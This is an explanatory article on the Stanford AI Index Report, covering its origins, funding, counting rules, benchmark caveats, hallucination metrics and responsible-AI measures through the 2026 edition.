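# The Stanford AI Index Report: measuring AI progress since 2017

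## What the AI Index is and who makes it

The AI Index is a yearly report that gathers data on artificial intelligence (AI) from many outside sources. The data include counts of research papers, AI models' test scores, investment totals, new laws and opinion polls. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI), in California, publishes the report free of charge. "AI Index" is also the name of the group that produces it, which consists of a small staff at Stanford and a steering committee from universities, companies and research institutes. Nine editions have appeared since 2017, the latest in April 2026. Most of the data in recent editions describe the year before the one in the title.

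The AI Index Report is for policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists and the general public. It mostly collects, checks and charts other organisations' data, so the quality of any one figure depends heavily on its source.

### The founders' aim and the first edition

Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford, conceived the project. At its launch on 30 November 2017, he told Stanford News (2017) that people discussing AI were in many ways "flying blind" because they lacked the data to evaluate activity in the field credibly. He wanted a "fact-based measuring stick". In *Towards the AI Index*, Shoham (2017) wrote that people were arguing over whether AI would raise productivity or eliminate jobs, lengthen lives or concentrate wealth. He expected them to go on disagreeing because so much was unknown, and he thought this made it more important to anchor the argument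 in the available facts. He thought it was the duty of AI researchers and practitioners to provide those facts, since they struggled to keep up with the field themselves and could hardly expect outsiders to do so alone. The people measuring AI would therefore come largely from the field, as they still do.

Shoham chaired the first steering committee. He recruited Raymond Perrault of SRI International, a research institute in California; the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; and Jack Clark, then at the AI company OpenAI. The committee hired one project manager, Calvin LeGassick.

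The first edition of the AI Index held at least 18 separate measures from academia, industry, open-source software and public interest, including published papers, course enrolment, startups, job openings, search terms and mentions in the media. It also assessed how close computers had come to human performance in speech recognition, question answering and recognising objects in images. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) sorts most of this material under two headings, "how much" for the volume of activity and "how good" for technical performance. The launch article, Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*, likened the index to gross domestic product and the S&P 500 stock index, but the comparison is loose because each of those is a single figure calculated by a settled method. The committee did try one composite, which combined trends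 in academia and industry to measure the field's liveliness, but labelled it exploratory.

Nearly every measure in that first edition was rising. The number of active AI startups had grown 14-fold since 2000, and venture capital investment sixfold. Enrolment in Stanford's introductory machine learning course had grown 45-fold in 30 years. The enrolment figure is weak evidence about AI worldwide, since it comes from one course at the university that made the report. Shoham also called the first edition very U.S.-centric.

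A year later, in *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report*, Shoham, Perrault and colleagues (2018) conceded that their 2017 data had leaned heavily toward North America. They blamed a shortage of partners elsewhere and denied any "intrinsic bias". The explanation is believable, but the data the committee could obtain still shaped the first edition's picture of AI. The 2018 edition broke down more measures by country, added patents, and gave a first, brief overview of government initiatives in the United States, China and Europe. It reported that 83 percent of the 2017 AI papers in Scopus, a large database of academic literature, originated outside the United States. Europe had the largest share of any region, at 28 percent.

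### AI100, the parent project

The AI Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which began at Stanford in December 2014. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, designed the study, and he and his wife Mary endowed it. Grosz and Stone (2018) explain in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* that AI100 assembles a panel of experts about every five years to reassess the field and its influence on society, and that it is meant to continue for at least a century. The first panel had 17 members and reported in September 2016 on how AI might affect life in North American cities by 2030.

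AI100's reviews are five years apart, which is a long time in this field. At the AI Index's launch in 2017, Russ Altman, then AI100's faculty director, said the study needed more continuous metrics to supplement its reviews. AI100 provided some of the first funding for the Index.

AI100 issued its third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, in November 2026. Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge led the panel. According to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the panel answered twelve standing questions that recur every five years and reviewed the 2021 panel's predictions to ask why insiders had underestimated what was coming.

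The AI Index reports data, while AI100 publishes the judgements of named experts, as their coverage of investment shows. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025. According to Smith's (2026) summary, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, Wooldridge's panel concluded that spending on AI infrastructure was propping up parts of the U.S. economy and fuelling fears of a financial bubble. But the AI Index also includes judgements. Perrault and Yolanda Gil, who head its committee, open the 2026 edition with the conclusion that AI "is scaling faster than the systems around it can adapt", which no single data series in the report could establish.

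Stanford HAI now administers AI100 and publishes the AI Index, and Altman sits on the AI Index's 2026 committee.

### Nine editions

The AI Index moved to Stanford HAI over a few years. The 2018 edition already bore the name of Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative. In the *2021 AI Index Report*, the team reported deeper connections with the institute and called the project "an independent initiative" there, a phrase still in use.

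The project's web page, Stanford HAI's *AI Index*, lists no 2020 edition among its past reports, but the committee probably did not skip one. The first two editions came out at the end of the year, while the 2021 edition, which its makers counted as the fourth, came out in March. This shift would leave a title year unused even if reports were not much more than a year apart.

Leadership has changed slowly. Clark and Perrault were co-directors for the 2021 edition, and Shoham was listed as founding director. Perrault signed the 2026 edition as co-chair with Gil, of the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Seven of the nine people on the 2018 committee were still members in 2026.

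The report has grown a good deal. The 2019 edition tracked three times as many data sets as the previous one. In 2020 the staff surveyed more than 140 readers, who asked for better coverage of technical performance, more data on diversity and ethics, and easier comparison between countries. The 2021 edition had seven chapters. The 2026 edition has nine and, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap*, runs to 423 pages. Science and medicine each have their own chapter for the first time, and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, collaborated on the science chapter.

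| Chapter in the 2026 edition | Pages | Examples of what it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Research and Development | 56 | notable models, computing power, papers, patents |
| 2. Technical Performance | 58 | model scores on tests, AI agents, robots |
| 3. Responsible AI | 45 | AI incidents, safety testing |
| 4. Economy | 60 | investment, adoption by companies, jobs |
| 5. Science | 24 | AI models for chemistry, biology and astronomy |
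| 6. Medicine | 33 | clinical tools and the evidence for them |
| 7. Education | 35 | student use of AI, school policies, new PhDs |
| 8. Policy and Governance | 37 | national strategies, laws, public supercomputers |
| 9. Public Opinion | 25 | attitudes to AI, trust in regulators |

The three longest chapters, on research, performance and the economy, make up nearly half of the report and cover much the same ground as the 2017 edition. Some subjects no longer have their own chapter. Diversity in AI had one in 2021, but in 2026 the gender gap among AI researchers is covered in the research and development chapter.

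### How the team produces an edition

The 2026 edition has seven staff and researchers. Sha Sajadieh is editor-in-chief and Loredana Fattorini manages the research. The other five are three affiliated researchers and two students. The steering committee has 18 members, including its two chairs.

A group of that size could not collect data on the whole field, so most of the data comes from partners. For 2026 Stanford HAI thanks seven organisations for data: Epoch AI, a research group that catalogues AI models; GitHub, which hosts open-source software; LinkedIn; the labour-market firm Lightcast; the analytics company Quid; Zeki, which tracks technical talent; and the consultancy McKinsey & Company. Their counting methods strongly affect the results. The suppliers in 2017 were mostly different, and included the publisher Elsevier, the job sites Indeed and Monster, and two teams at Google.

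Each chapter also has a list of named contributors, who provided data, analysis, advice or commentary. The medicine chapter lists 39 people, while the science chapter lists 11. Committee members are listed under their fields. Altman, a professor of bioengineering and medicine, contributed to the medicine chapter, and Brynjolfsson to the one on the economy. The lists also include employees of the data suppliers, with at least five people from McKinsey under responsible AI. The lists do not separate people who supplied a figure from those who analysed or commented on it, so they do not show who checked what.

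The staff say that human researchers wrote the report and that they used ChatGPT and Claude to refine and copy edit drafts. Both chatbots come from companies whose models the report assesses, but this use is modest and disclosed, so it gives little reason to doubt the figures. A Google AI image generator produced the illustrations.

### Funding and independence

The team promotes its independence in the introduction to the 2026 edition, arguing that demand for neutral measurement is greater because much of the data on AI comes from organisations with a stake in the technology's success. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) describes the team as an independent source of insight in the same sentence that reports its briefings to Accenture, IBM, Wells Fargo and Fidelity.

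Companies with such a stake helped pay for the first edition, which was funded by AI100, Google, Microsoft and Toutiao, the Chinese news service of ByteDance. Today Stanford HAI relies on philanthropic support, and its web page for the 2026 edition, *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), has a link for gifts to the AI Index in particular. The 2026 edition and the project's web page both show supporting partners only as logos, with no written names, sums or terms. An unofficial wiki, Business Data Solutions' *AI Index* (2026), lists the funders as Google, the U.S. National Science Foundation, OpenAI, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Quid and the technology services company Infosys. Stanford's own text does not confirm that list, and the wiki contains at least one mistake, since it connects Schmidt Sciences with the medicine chapter instead of the science chapter. If the list is right, Google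 and OpenAI help pay for a report that compares their models with those of competitors, and Quid both funds the report and supplies data for it.

The committee's ties are easier to establish because the report lists each member's employer. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. James Manyika works at Google, Juan Carlos Niebles at the business software company Salesforce, and Shoham at AI21 Labs, which develops language models. All three also hold university posts. A fifth member, Terah Lyons, works at the bank JPMorgan Chase. Some members took these jobs after joining the committee. In 2018, Manyika was at the McKinsey Global Institute and Lyons was at the Partnership on AI, which brings companies and nonprofits together. One of the nine members came from an AI developer that year, compared with four of 18 in 2026, if Salesforce counts as an AI developer.

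The 2026 edition reports that Anthropic's top model led all others in March 2026, and Anthropic co-founder Clark sits on the committee. This looks awkward, but the ranking is based on scores from Arena, an outside leaderboard, and Clark is not a named contributor to any chapter. Niebles and Shoham both contributed to the chapter on technical performance, where the report compares AI models, and Manyika contributed to the chapters on the economy and on science. None of this is evidence that anyone altered the figures. People who build AI systems know things about testing them that outsiders do not, and Stanford HAI openly describes the committee as a group of experts from academia and industry.

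Neither the front matter of the 2026 edition nor the project's web page contains a rule on conflicts of interest, such as a requirement that committee members stay out of decisions about their own employers' models. Readers have to rely on disclosure and on the raw data behind every chart, which the team posts online. Readers can use the data to check whether a chart is accurate, but the data are less help in judging the committee's earlier choices, such as which tests to include or drop. A member with a conflict of interest could have the most influence on those choices.

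## How the report counts AI activity and scores AI models

Most of the AI Index's headline figures depend on a rule for what counts as AI. The 2026 edition explains many of these rules in a methods appendix, and several change the results a good deal.

### Papers and patents

To count AI papers, Stanford HAI starts with the English-language papers classified as computer science by OpenAlex, an open database of more than 260 million publications. The CSO Classifier, a computer program, searches each title and abstract for any of 2,369 AI topics or words with related meanings, then labels the paper. Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 AI papers for 2024 this way, or 40.9 percent of all computer science papers in the database. The count may leave out a medical study that uses AI to read X-rays, because the search starts with computer science papers.

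Each paper counts once for every country where its authors work. If four papers have authors only in the United States, four only in China and two in both, each country gets six papers, and the country totals add up to 12 even though there are only ten papers. For the same reason, the totals for the ten places in the edition's chart of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024 add up to 155.

In the yearly chart of country shares, however, the percentages add up to 100, apparently because the team divides each country's count by the sum of all the counts. In the example, each country would have a 50 percent share, although it took part in 60 percent of the papers.

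Missing data is a bigger problem than double counting. For 2024, the authors' country is unknown in 39.3 percent of cases, a jump that Stanford HAI attributes to changes in the database's coverage. China's published share is 17.8 percent, but excluding the unknowns raises it to about 29 percent. The U.S. share fell by 3 percentage points that year, and missing records may explain some of the drop.

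The team counts patents differently, assigning each one to the authority that first granted it. An American company's patent therefore counts as Chinese if China's patent office grants it first. On this basis, China had 74 percent of the AI patents granted in 2024.

### Notable models and open-source projects

The Index counts AI models using Epoch AI's list of notable models, which Epoch AI picks by hand for reasons such as a state-of-the-art result, historical importance or a high number of citations. Epoch AI keeps adding models from past years, so the counts depend on when the Index team copies the list. Stanford HAI's chapter *Research and Development* (2026) used a copy from 12 February when it was first published in April, and a later revision used one from 22 April.

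| Notable models released in 2025 | List of 12 February 2026 | List of 22 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 59 |
| China | 30 | 35 |
| South Korea | 5 | 8 |
| Industry alone | 87 of 95 | 93 of 102 |
| Academia alone | 1 | 2 |

Ten weeks of additions raised the U.S. count by 18 percent but hardly changed the ratio between the United States and China. They did reverse the comparison between 2024 and 2025 in the chart that sorts models by how developers release them, where the 2025 count rose from 95 models to 102 while the 2024 count stayed at 98. The revised edition still opens its chapter by reporting that fewer notable models came out in 2025 than in 2024. That statement may still be correct, because the chart can omit some models, but a difference this small is too easily reversed to be a headline finding.

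The claim that industry produced over 90 percent of notable models is more reliable, since both lists support it. Companies working without university partners made 93 of the 102 models Epoch AI chose. This figure does not measure industry's share of all AI models or research. Developers uploaded more than a million models to the sharing platform Hugging Face in 2025, most of them far too minor for Epoch AI's list, and universities still produced 68 percent of AI papers in 2024, leaving aside those with unknown affiliations. But very few of the models experts consider important now come from universities, which is a significant change for a field that developed in them.

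GitHub's count of open-source AI projects depends heavily on whether it requires a minimum number of stars, the marks that users give to projects they like. There were about 5.6 million projects in 2025, but only 206,880 had at least ten stars. GitHub also includes projects that depend on SciPy, a general library for scientific computing, so some of the 5.6 million may have little to do with AI.

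### Investment, jobs and adoption

The investment figures come from Quid, which searches over 8 million company profiles for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning". It keeps companies that have received more than $1.5 million since 2015. The search covers business descriptions and websites, so a company can enter the data by describing itself as an AI company. All the money it raises then appears to count, whatever share it spends on AI. Quid's sources also miss some deals with undisclosed amounts.

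By this count, private investment in U.S. companies in 2025 was 23 times the $12.4 billion invested in China. Stanford HAI warns that the comparison probably understates Chinese spending, because it leaves out government guidance funds, through which the Chinese state invests in industries it wants to promote. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), Stanford HAI's news summary of the edition, cites an estimate that these funds invested $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, but gives no figure for AI alone.

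Spread over 24 years, $912 billion is $38 billion a year. If the funds had invested that much in 2025 and put all of it into AI, China's total would be about $50 billion and the U.S. lead would shrink from 23 times to about six. If a tenth had gone to AI, the lead would be nearly 18 times. The funds may have invested more than their average in 2025, and Quid may already count some of their money, since its data include stakes held by governments. The United States is well ahead under all these assumptions, but the "23 times" figure measures private deals and is a poor guide to how much each country spends on AI.

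Lightcast, which supplies the job figures, gathers postings from more than 51,000 websites. It has a list of over 300 AI skills, and a posting that mentions any one of them counts as an AI job. The list includes machine learning and neural networks, but also ChatGPT, servomotors, screen readers and interactive kiosks, so a shop's ad for a marketing assistant who can use ChatGPT counts as an AI job. Lightcast added 24 skills for the 2026 edition, which can raise the count even if employers want the same people as before. LinkedIn is stricter in its own data, counting members as AI talent only if they list at least two AI engineering skills or have worked in an AI job.

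The finding that 88 percent of organisations use AI comes from an online survey of 1,993 people in 105 countries, which McKinsey ran in June and July 2025. Of these participants, 38 percent worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of world GDP, which corrects for differences in response between countries but not for the large share of big companies. The 88 percent is best read as describing the kind of organisation whose staff answer McKinsey surveys. It also includes organisations that make only limited use of AI. The same edition reports that the deployment of AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, was still in single digits in nearly all business functions.

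Stanford HAI's own publications give different figures for adoption by individuals. The 2026 edition puts generative AI adoption in the United Arab Emirates at 64 percent, while Lynch's summary puts it at 54 percent. The higher figure is almost certainly right, because the edition's figures for both the Emirates and Singapore, 64 and 61 percent, match Microsoft's estimates for 2025, which rank the Emirates first in the world. Microsoft measures adoption as a share of working-age adults, according to the data publisher Our World in Data.

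According to the same takeaway, generative AI reached 53 percent of the population within three years, and the United States ranks 24th at 28.3 percent. The two percentages can hardly come from the same measure, since Microsoft's estimate for the whole world is 16.3 percent. The takeaway has no source for either, and a reader could easily conclude that Americans use AI about half as much as the average person.

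### Benchmark scores

The Index takes its benchmark scores from leaderboards, public repositories, and companies' own papers, blog posts and product releases. According to the appendix, the team assumes that the scores companies report are "accurate and factual". Yet Gil and Perrault warn in the same edition's introduction that independent testing does not always confirm developers' results. The assumption is understandable, because a staff of seven could not rerun dozens of tests. It is riskiest for the newest models, which outsiders have had little time to test.

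Some of the best-known results are given as a percentage of a human baseline, which is easy to misread. The edition reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real problems in open-source software, rose in one year from 60 percent to near 100 percent of the human baseline. This percentage is the model's score divided by the human score. Stanford HAI publishes both scores for OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. The best model completed 66.3 percent of the tasks and people completed 72.35 percent, so the model reached about 92 percent of the human baseline while failing about a third of the tasks. "Near 100 percent" on SWE-bench Verified likewise means that models did almost as well as the people in the comparison, who may have failed many tasks themselves. A model that does better than those people scores above 100 percent.

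The edition's figure of 2.7% for the lead of American models over Chinese ones means little, because it is a percentage of a rating with an arbitrary zero point. The ratings come from Arena, a leaderboard that asks people to compare answers from two unnamed models and turns their votes into ratings like those in chess. In early 2026 the top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model 1,464, and the edition's percentage is the 39-point gap divided by the Chinese score. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the lead would fall to 1.6%, even with the same votes. The gap in points is more useful. Under the standard chess formula, the higher-rated model should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) of the votes, or about 56%. This supports the edition's conclusion that the two countries' best models are close, at least in how much Arena's voters like their answers.

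The tests contain mistakes. Stanford HAI's 2026 edition cites a review that found that between 2 and 42 percent of the questions in common benchmarks were invalid. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) describes how Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong of Stanford looked for such questions. They used statistics to pick out those that unusually many models got wrong, and a language model then helped decide which ones needed a human check. Across nine popular benchmarks, 84 percent of the questions they flagged were flawed. One test had "$5" as its correct answer and marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" wrong.

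Such errors can change rankings. Correcting one benchmark moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third from the bottom to second from the top. The article also says that up to one in twenty benchmarks are invalid, but this probably means one in twenty questions, since the method examines individual questions. Koyejo contributed to the 2026 chapter on technical performance, so the team knows about these problems, but readers can't see them in a chart of scores.

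Stanford HAI has warned for years about the measures its own report uses. It titled its announcement of the 2021 edition *Annual index finds AI is 'industrializing' but needs better metrics and testing*. In Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), steering committee member Vanessa Parli said that models had reached 80 to 90 percent accuracy on most benchmarks, which left little room for improvement. The best score on ImageNet, an image recognition test, was 91 percent in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 percentage points in 2022. Parli pointed out that ChatGPT did well on some benchmarks but still gave wrong answers when people used it. She wanted tests that also covered bias and toxicity.

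The team looked at some 50 benchmarks for the 2023 edition and published just over 20, leaving some out because they showed so little progress. This is sensible, since readers learn little from a flat line near the top of a chart. But if the team keeps replacing saturated tests with harder ones on which models have just begun to improve, the charts will show steep progress in every edition, whether or not AI is improving faster than before. So steep curves are weak evidence for the 2026 edition's claim that AI capability is accelerating.

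AI models now reach high scores on new tests quickly. On Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on real-world tasks, the success rate rose from 20 percent in 2025 to 77.3 percent by April 2026, according to Lynch. In cybersecurity tests, agents solved 93 percent of problems, up from 15 percent in 2024. A yearly report cannot keep up with changes of this size. The scores in the 2026 edition date from early that year, so its benchmark chapter is useful as a record of how models performed then, but not as a guide to what they can do now.

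### The Grok 4 emissions estimate

In the 2026 edition, the AI Index team estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, emitted 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. The team multiplied the number of chips by the training time to get chip-hours, then used a published calculator to convert these into emissions. The result depends on the type of chip and on how clean the local electricity is. When developers disclose little, the team relies on assumptions. It infers the location of the computers from where the developers work, although a data centre can be far away. For newer chips such as Nvidia's H100, it substitutes the older A100, which has a lower power rating, so the estimates for models trained on newer chips are probably too low.

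Perrault told IEEE Spectrum in April 2026 that readers should interpret the estimates with caution, and that the one for Grok relied heavily on inputs inferred from public reporting. He added that Epoch AI's own estimate was about 140,000 tons, nearly double the edition's 72,816. Both figures indicate very large emissions, but neither is reliable to five digits. The edition also understates the scale by saying only that 72,816 tons is more than the 63 tons an average car emits in its lifetime, when it is more than a thousand times as much.

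The first version of the chapter said that answering a year of queries with OpenAI's GPT-4o might use more water than 12 million people drink in a year. The revised edition corrects this to 1.2 million, which matches its chart and works out at three litres per person per day.

### Funk and Smith's objection

Even an exact count might not measure what readers care about. Technology researcher Jeffrey Funk and economist Gary Smith argued this about the 2019 edition in *Stanford's AI Index Report*, published by Mind Matters in 2020. They called the Index a "well-intentioned hodgepodge" of data related to AI and denied that it tracked AI's progress. They recalled that investors during the dot-com bubble judged companies by website visitors instead of profits, and that companies found ways to inflate the visitor numbers. Funk and Smith thought that papers and conference attendance measured AI's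 value no better.

Funk and Smith wanted to know whether AI was making anyone more productive. They suggested looking first at advertising, e-commerce and news, where AI already had some successes, and then following its spread into harder fields such as law and health care. They saw very little effect on the economy so far, and noted that U.S. productivity growth had fallen from about 3 percent a year to about 0.5 percent. They also complained that companies were labelling mundane algorithms as AI, which Quid's keyword search has no obvious way to detect.

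They were too pessimistic about the technology. They doubted that AI would soon get far beyond "low-hanging fruit" like board games and search engines, but the 2026 edition reports models that match or beat human baselines on PhD-level science questions. Their point about measurement, which later editions partly address, does not depend on that forecast. The 2026 edition reports studies that found productivity gains of 14 to 26 percent in customer support and software development, with weaker or even negative effects in tasks that need more judgement. Employment of U.S. software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20 percent since 2024, while the number of older developers has kept growing. The edition also estimates that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to U.S. consumers by early 2026. Productivity statistics largely miss this value because many people use the tools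 for free.

These additions address the criticism that the Index ignores AI's effects, but the evidence is weaker than the precise numbers suggest. The productivity gains come from studies of particular jobs and cannot simply be extrapolated to a whole economy. The fall in young developers' employment coincides with the spread of AI, but other causes could have contributed. Lynch's summary goes further than the report with its claim that AI's disruption of work "has moved from prediction to reality".

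Brynjolfsson, one of the economy chapter's contributors, is an author of several works it cites, including *What is Generative AI Worth?* and one on AI and employment. He is a leading economist in this area, so it would be odd to leave his research out, but the chapter is not an independent check on it.

The 2026 edition still includes much of what Funk and Smith disliked. It counts 101,120 attendees at AI conferences and 18.2 million new stars on GitHub. These numbers measure attention to AI, and it is reasonable for a yearly report to record them. None of the edition's 15 main takeaways gives a figure for AI's effect on economy-wide productivity, which Funk and Smith most wanted to see.

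## How the report measures responsible AI

The AI Index has had a separate chapter on the ethics and safety of AI since 2021. The team first called it "Ethical Challenges of AI Applications", then renamed it "Technical AI Ethics" in 2022 and "Responsible AI" in 2024. The *AI Index Report 2026* divides responsible AI into 14 dimensions in three layers.

| Layer | Subject | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
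| 1. Core function and behaviours | What AI systems should achieve | validity and reliability, privacy, data stewardship, fairness and bias, transparency and auditability, explainability, autonomy and human agency, environmental sustainability, factuality and truthfulness |
| 2. System integrity and risk controls | How people manage the risks | security, safety, robustness |
| 3. Governance, accountability and enforcement | Who is responsible and how people can challenge decisions | accountability and liability, human oversight and contestability |

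The framework is much broader than the data. Stanford HAI concedes that there is little information linking actual AI systems to these dimensions. For example, the report includes a definition and an example of human oversight, but no figures on it.

### Incidents

Stanford HAI takes its main count of AI incidents from the AI Incident Database, an open collection of documented cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. The database lists 362 incidents for 2025, up 55 percent from 233 in 2024. The yearly count stayed under 100 until 2022. Human editors review each submission, which makes the records more reliable but slows the process. The database leans toward English-language media and well-publicised cases. Editors keep adding cases to past years, so the totals for 2024 and 2025 are not final.

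The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an automated monitor that searches the news in several languages for AI incidents. It recorded 435 in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database has for all of 2025. Stanford HAI points out that both sources show a sharp increase. Both depend heavily on media coverage, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a rise in incidents than it would be if they were independent.

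The counts could be rising because AI is doing more harm each time people use it, because more people use it, or because journalists report more of what goes wrong. If use grew by 55 percent and the risk of each use stayed the same, incidents would also grow by 55 percent. Neither database records how much people use AI, so the counts can't be converted into a rate of incidents per use. The counts also don't measure severity. Stanford HAI's examples from 2025 include antisemitic output from xAI's chatbot Grok and a wave of scams that used deepfake videos to impersonate the Chinese actor Jin Dong.

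A survey of organisations that Stanford HAI ran with McKinsey comes closest to measuring a rate of incidents. The share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8 percent in both 2024 and 2025. Stanford HAI still writes that incidents increased, because the share of affected organisations with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent. But the share with ten or more fell from 11 to 8 percent. If we take the middle of each range and count "10+" as ten, the average barely rose, from about 4.1 incidents per affected organisation in 2024 to 4.2 in 2025. Deepfakes and scams mostly hurt the public, so the survey does not show that the databases are wrong. But it is a good reason not to treat the databases' growth as proof that AI is becoming more dangerous to use.

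### What developers report

The team also checked whether the developers of seven well-known models had published results on nine capability benchmarks and nine benchmarks for safety and responsible AI.

| Model | Capability benchmarks reported | Responsible AI benchmarks reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
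| Mistral 3 Large | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| All seven | 36 of 63 | 5 of 63 |

Stanford HAI writes that almost all leading developers report capability results, while results on responsible AI are sparse. The gap exists, but only 57 percent of the capability table is filled in, and three models account for two thirds of those entries.

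A developer with an empty cell may still have tested its model. Stanford HAI notes that companies run internal evaluations and have people attack their models to find weaknesses, but rarely publish results that outsiders can compare. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found a similar imbalance in what 13 companies disclose. Twelve had published evaluations of their model's capabilities, but only four had evaluated its risks before release and published the results with the model. Only IBM disclosed enough for outsiders to repeat its risk evaluation.

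Even a full table would not show which models are safest, because the tests measure very different things. HarmBench and StrongREJECT test whether a model resists harmful requests, and BBQ measures social bias. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and Cybench tests hacking skill. A high score on WMDP or Cybench is a warning sign unless safeguards prevent misuse. Elsewhere, the same edition presents AI agents' rising success on cybersecurity problems as technical progress.

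Some safety tests may also measure little besides general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score per model, then calculated how closely each safety test's ranking of chat models followed their capability ranking. About half the safety tests mostly tracked capability. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the correlation was 81 percent. A company can improve such a score just by training a larger model, then present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

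The tests in the AI Index's table do fairly well by this standard. Correlations with capability were between −28 and −43 percent for three kinds of attack on HarmBench, and −37 percent for BBQ's ambiguous questions, so greater capability alone did not improve these scores. The correlation was 77 percent for BBQ's other questions, whose context makes the answer clear. A tick for BBQ therefore means little unless the developer specifies which questions it used. For WMDP, Ren and colleagues reversed the scores so that higher meant safer, and found correlations between −81 and −88 percent, which means more capable models tended to have more dangerous knowledge. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and new training methods may have changed some of these relationships.

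### Safety grades

The chapter includes safety scores from outside testers. Most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1 on HELM Safety, a Stanford suite of five tests that includes BBQ and HarmBench. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the suite may no longer be fine-grained enough to distinguish the best models.

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime and child exploitation, and grades systems on a five-step scale from "poor" to "excellent". Most systems received "good" or "very good" under normal use. When testers tried to bypass their safeguards with adversarial prompts, nearly every system did worse, some by a full grade or more. The chapter's highlights report a drop for all models tested, which is a slight overstatement.

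These results are useful evidence that a model with a good grade in ordinary use can still be vulnerable to deliberate attack. They are less useful for choosing a model, because the attack test is a beta version that identifies models only by number, and the models named in the ordinary-use test include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 2, which were both well over a year old when the edition appeared.

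### Hallucination rates from 22 to 94 percent

The chapter reports hallucination rates of 22 to 94 percent across 26 leading models. The highest rate does not mean that the worst model makes things up in 94 percent of its answers.

One of the report's responsible AI measures comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 factual questions by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The questions are hard; an example in *Beyond Confidence* (2026) asks in which year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". Models have no search tools, and the instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another AI model marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

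Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the hallucination rate as

incorrect ÷ (partly correct + incorrect + not attempted).

The formula excludes correct answers. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not give the right one, so an accurate model that seldom declines can have a very high rate. Two invented models, each asked 1,000 questions and giving no partly correct answers, illustrate this.

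| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 200 |
| Incorrect | 370 | 240 |
| Not attempted | 30 | 560 |
| Hallucination rate | 370 ÷ 400 = 92.5% | 240 ÷ 800 = 30% |
| Share of its answers that are wrong | 370 ÷ 970 = 38% | 240 ÷ 440 = 55% |

Model A has three times the hallucination rate of Model B, yet its answers are more often right. Real models show a similar effect. In the benchmark's first published results, GPT-5 at its high setting got 39 percent of the questions right, which tied for the best accuracy, but its hallucination rate was 81 percent. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16 percent right, with a hallucination rate of 26 percent. These figures imply that GPT-5 answered about 49 percent of all questions wrongly and Haiku about 22 percent. Leaving aside partly correct answers, 56 percent of GPT-5's answers and 58 percent of Haiku's were wrong, so Haiku's answers were no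 more reliable. Haiku made fewer errors because it declined to answer far more often, which is valuable in medicine or law.

A lower hallucination rate does not imply that a model knows more or is better at recognising when it is unsure, although Stanford HAI writes that it does. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The benchmark's main score, the Omniscience Index, is a better guide. It subtracts the number of incorrect answers from the number of correct ones and expresses the result as a percentage of all questions. Model A would score 23 and Model B −4. The chapter explains this score too, but its highlights give only the hallucination rates.

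The same highlight adds to the confusion by mixing results from two tests. Right after the hallucination rates, it reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2 to 64.4 percent when users stated a false belief of their own. That result comes from KaBLE, a separate test of whether models can tell what someone believes from what is true. The chapter also reports hallucination rates of 1.8 to 5.4 percent from a leaderboard that tests how often models add false information when they summarise documents. Stanford HAI warns that readers cannot compare these rates with those from AA-Omniscience.

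### Transparency

According to the chapter's highlights, AI companies "grew less transparent this year". The evidence is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main AI model, including its training data, risks and use. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The researchers behind the index, several of them at Stanford, changed a good deal between rounds.

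| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40 |
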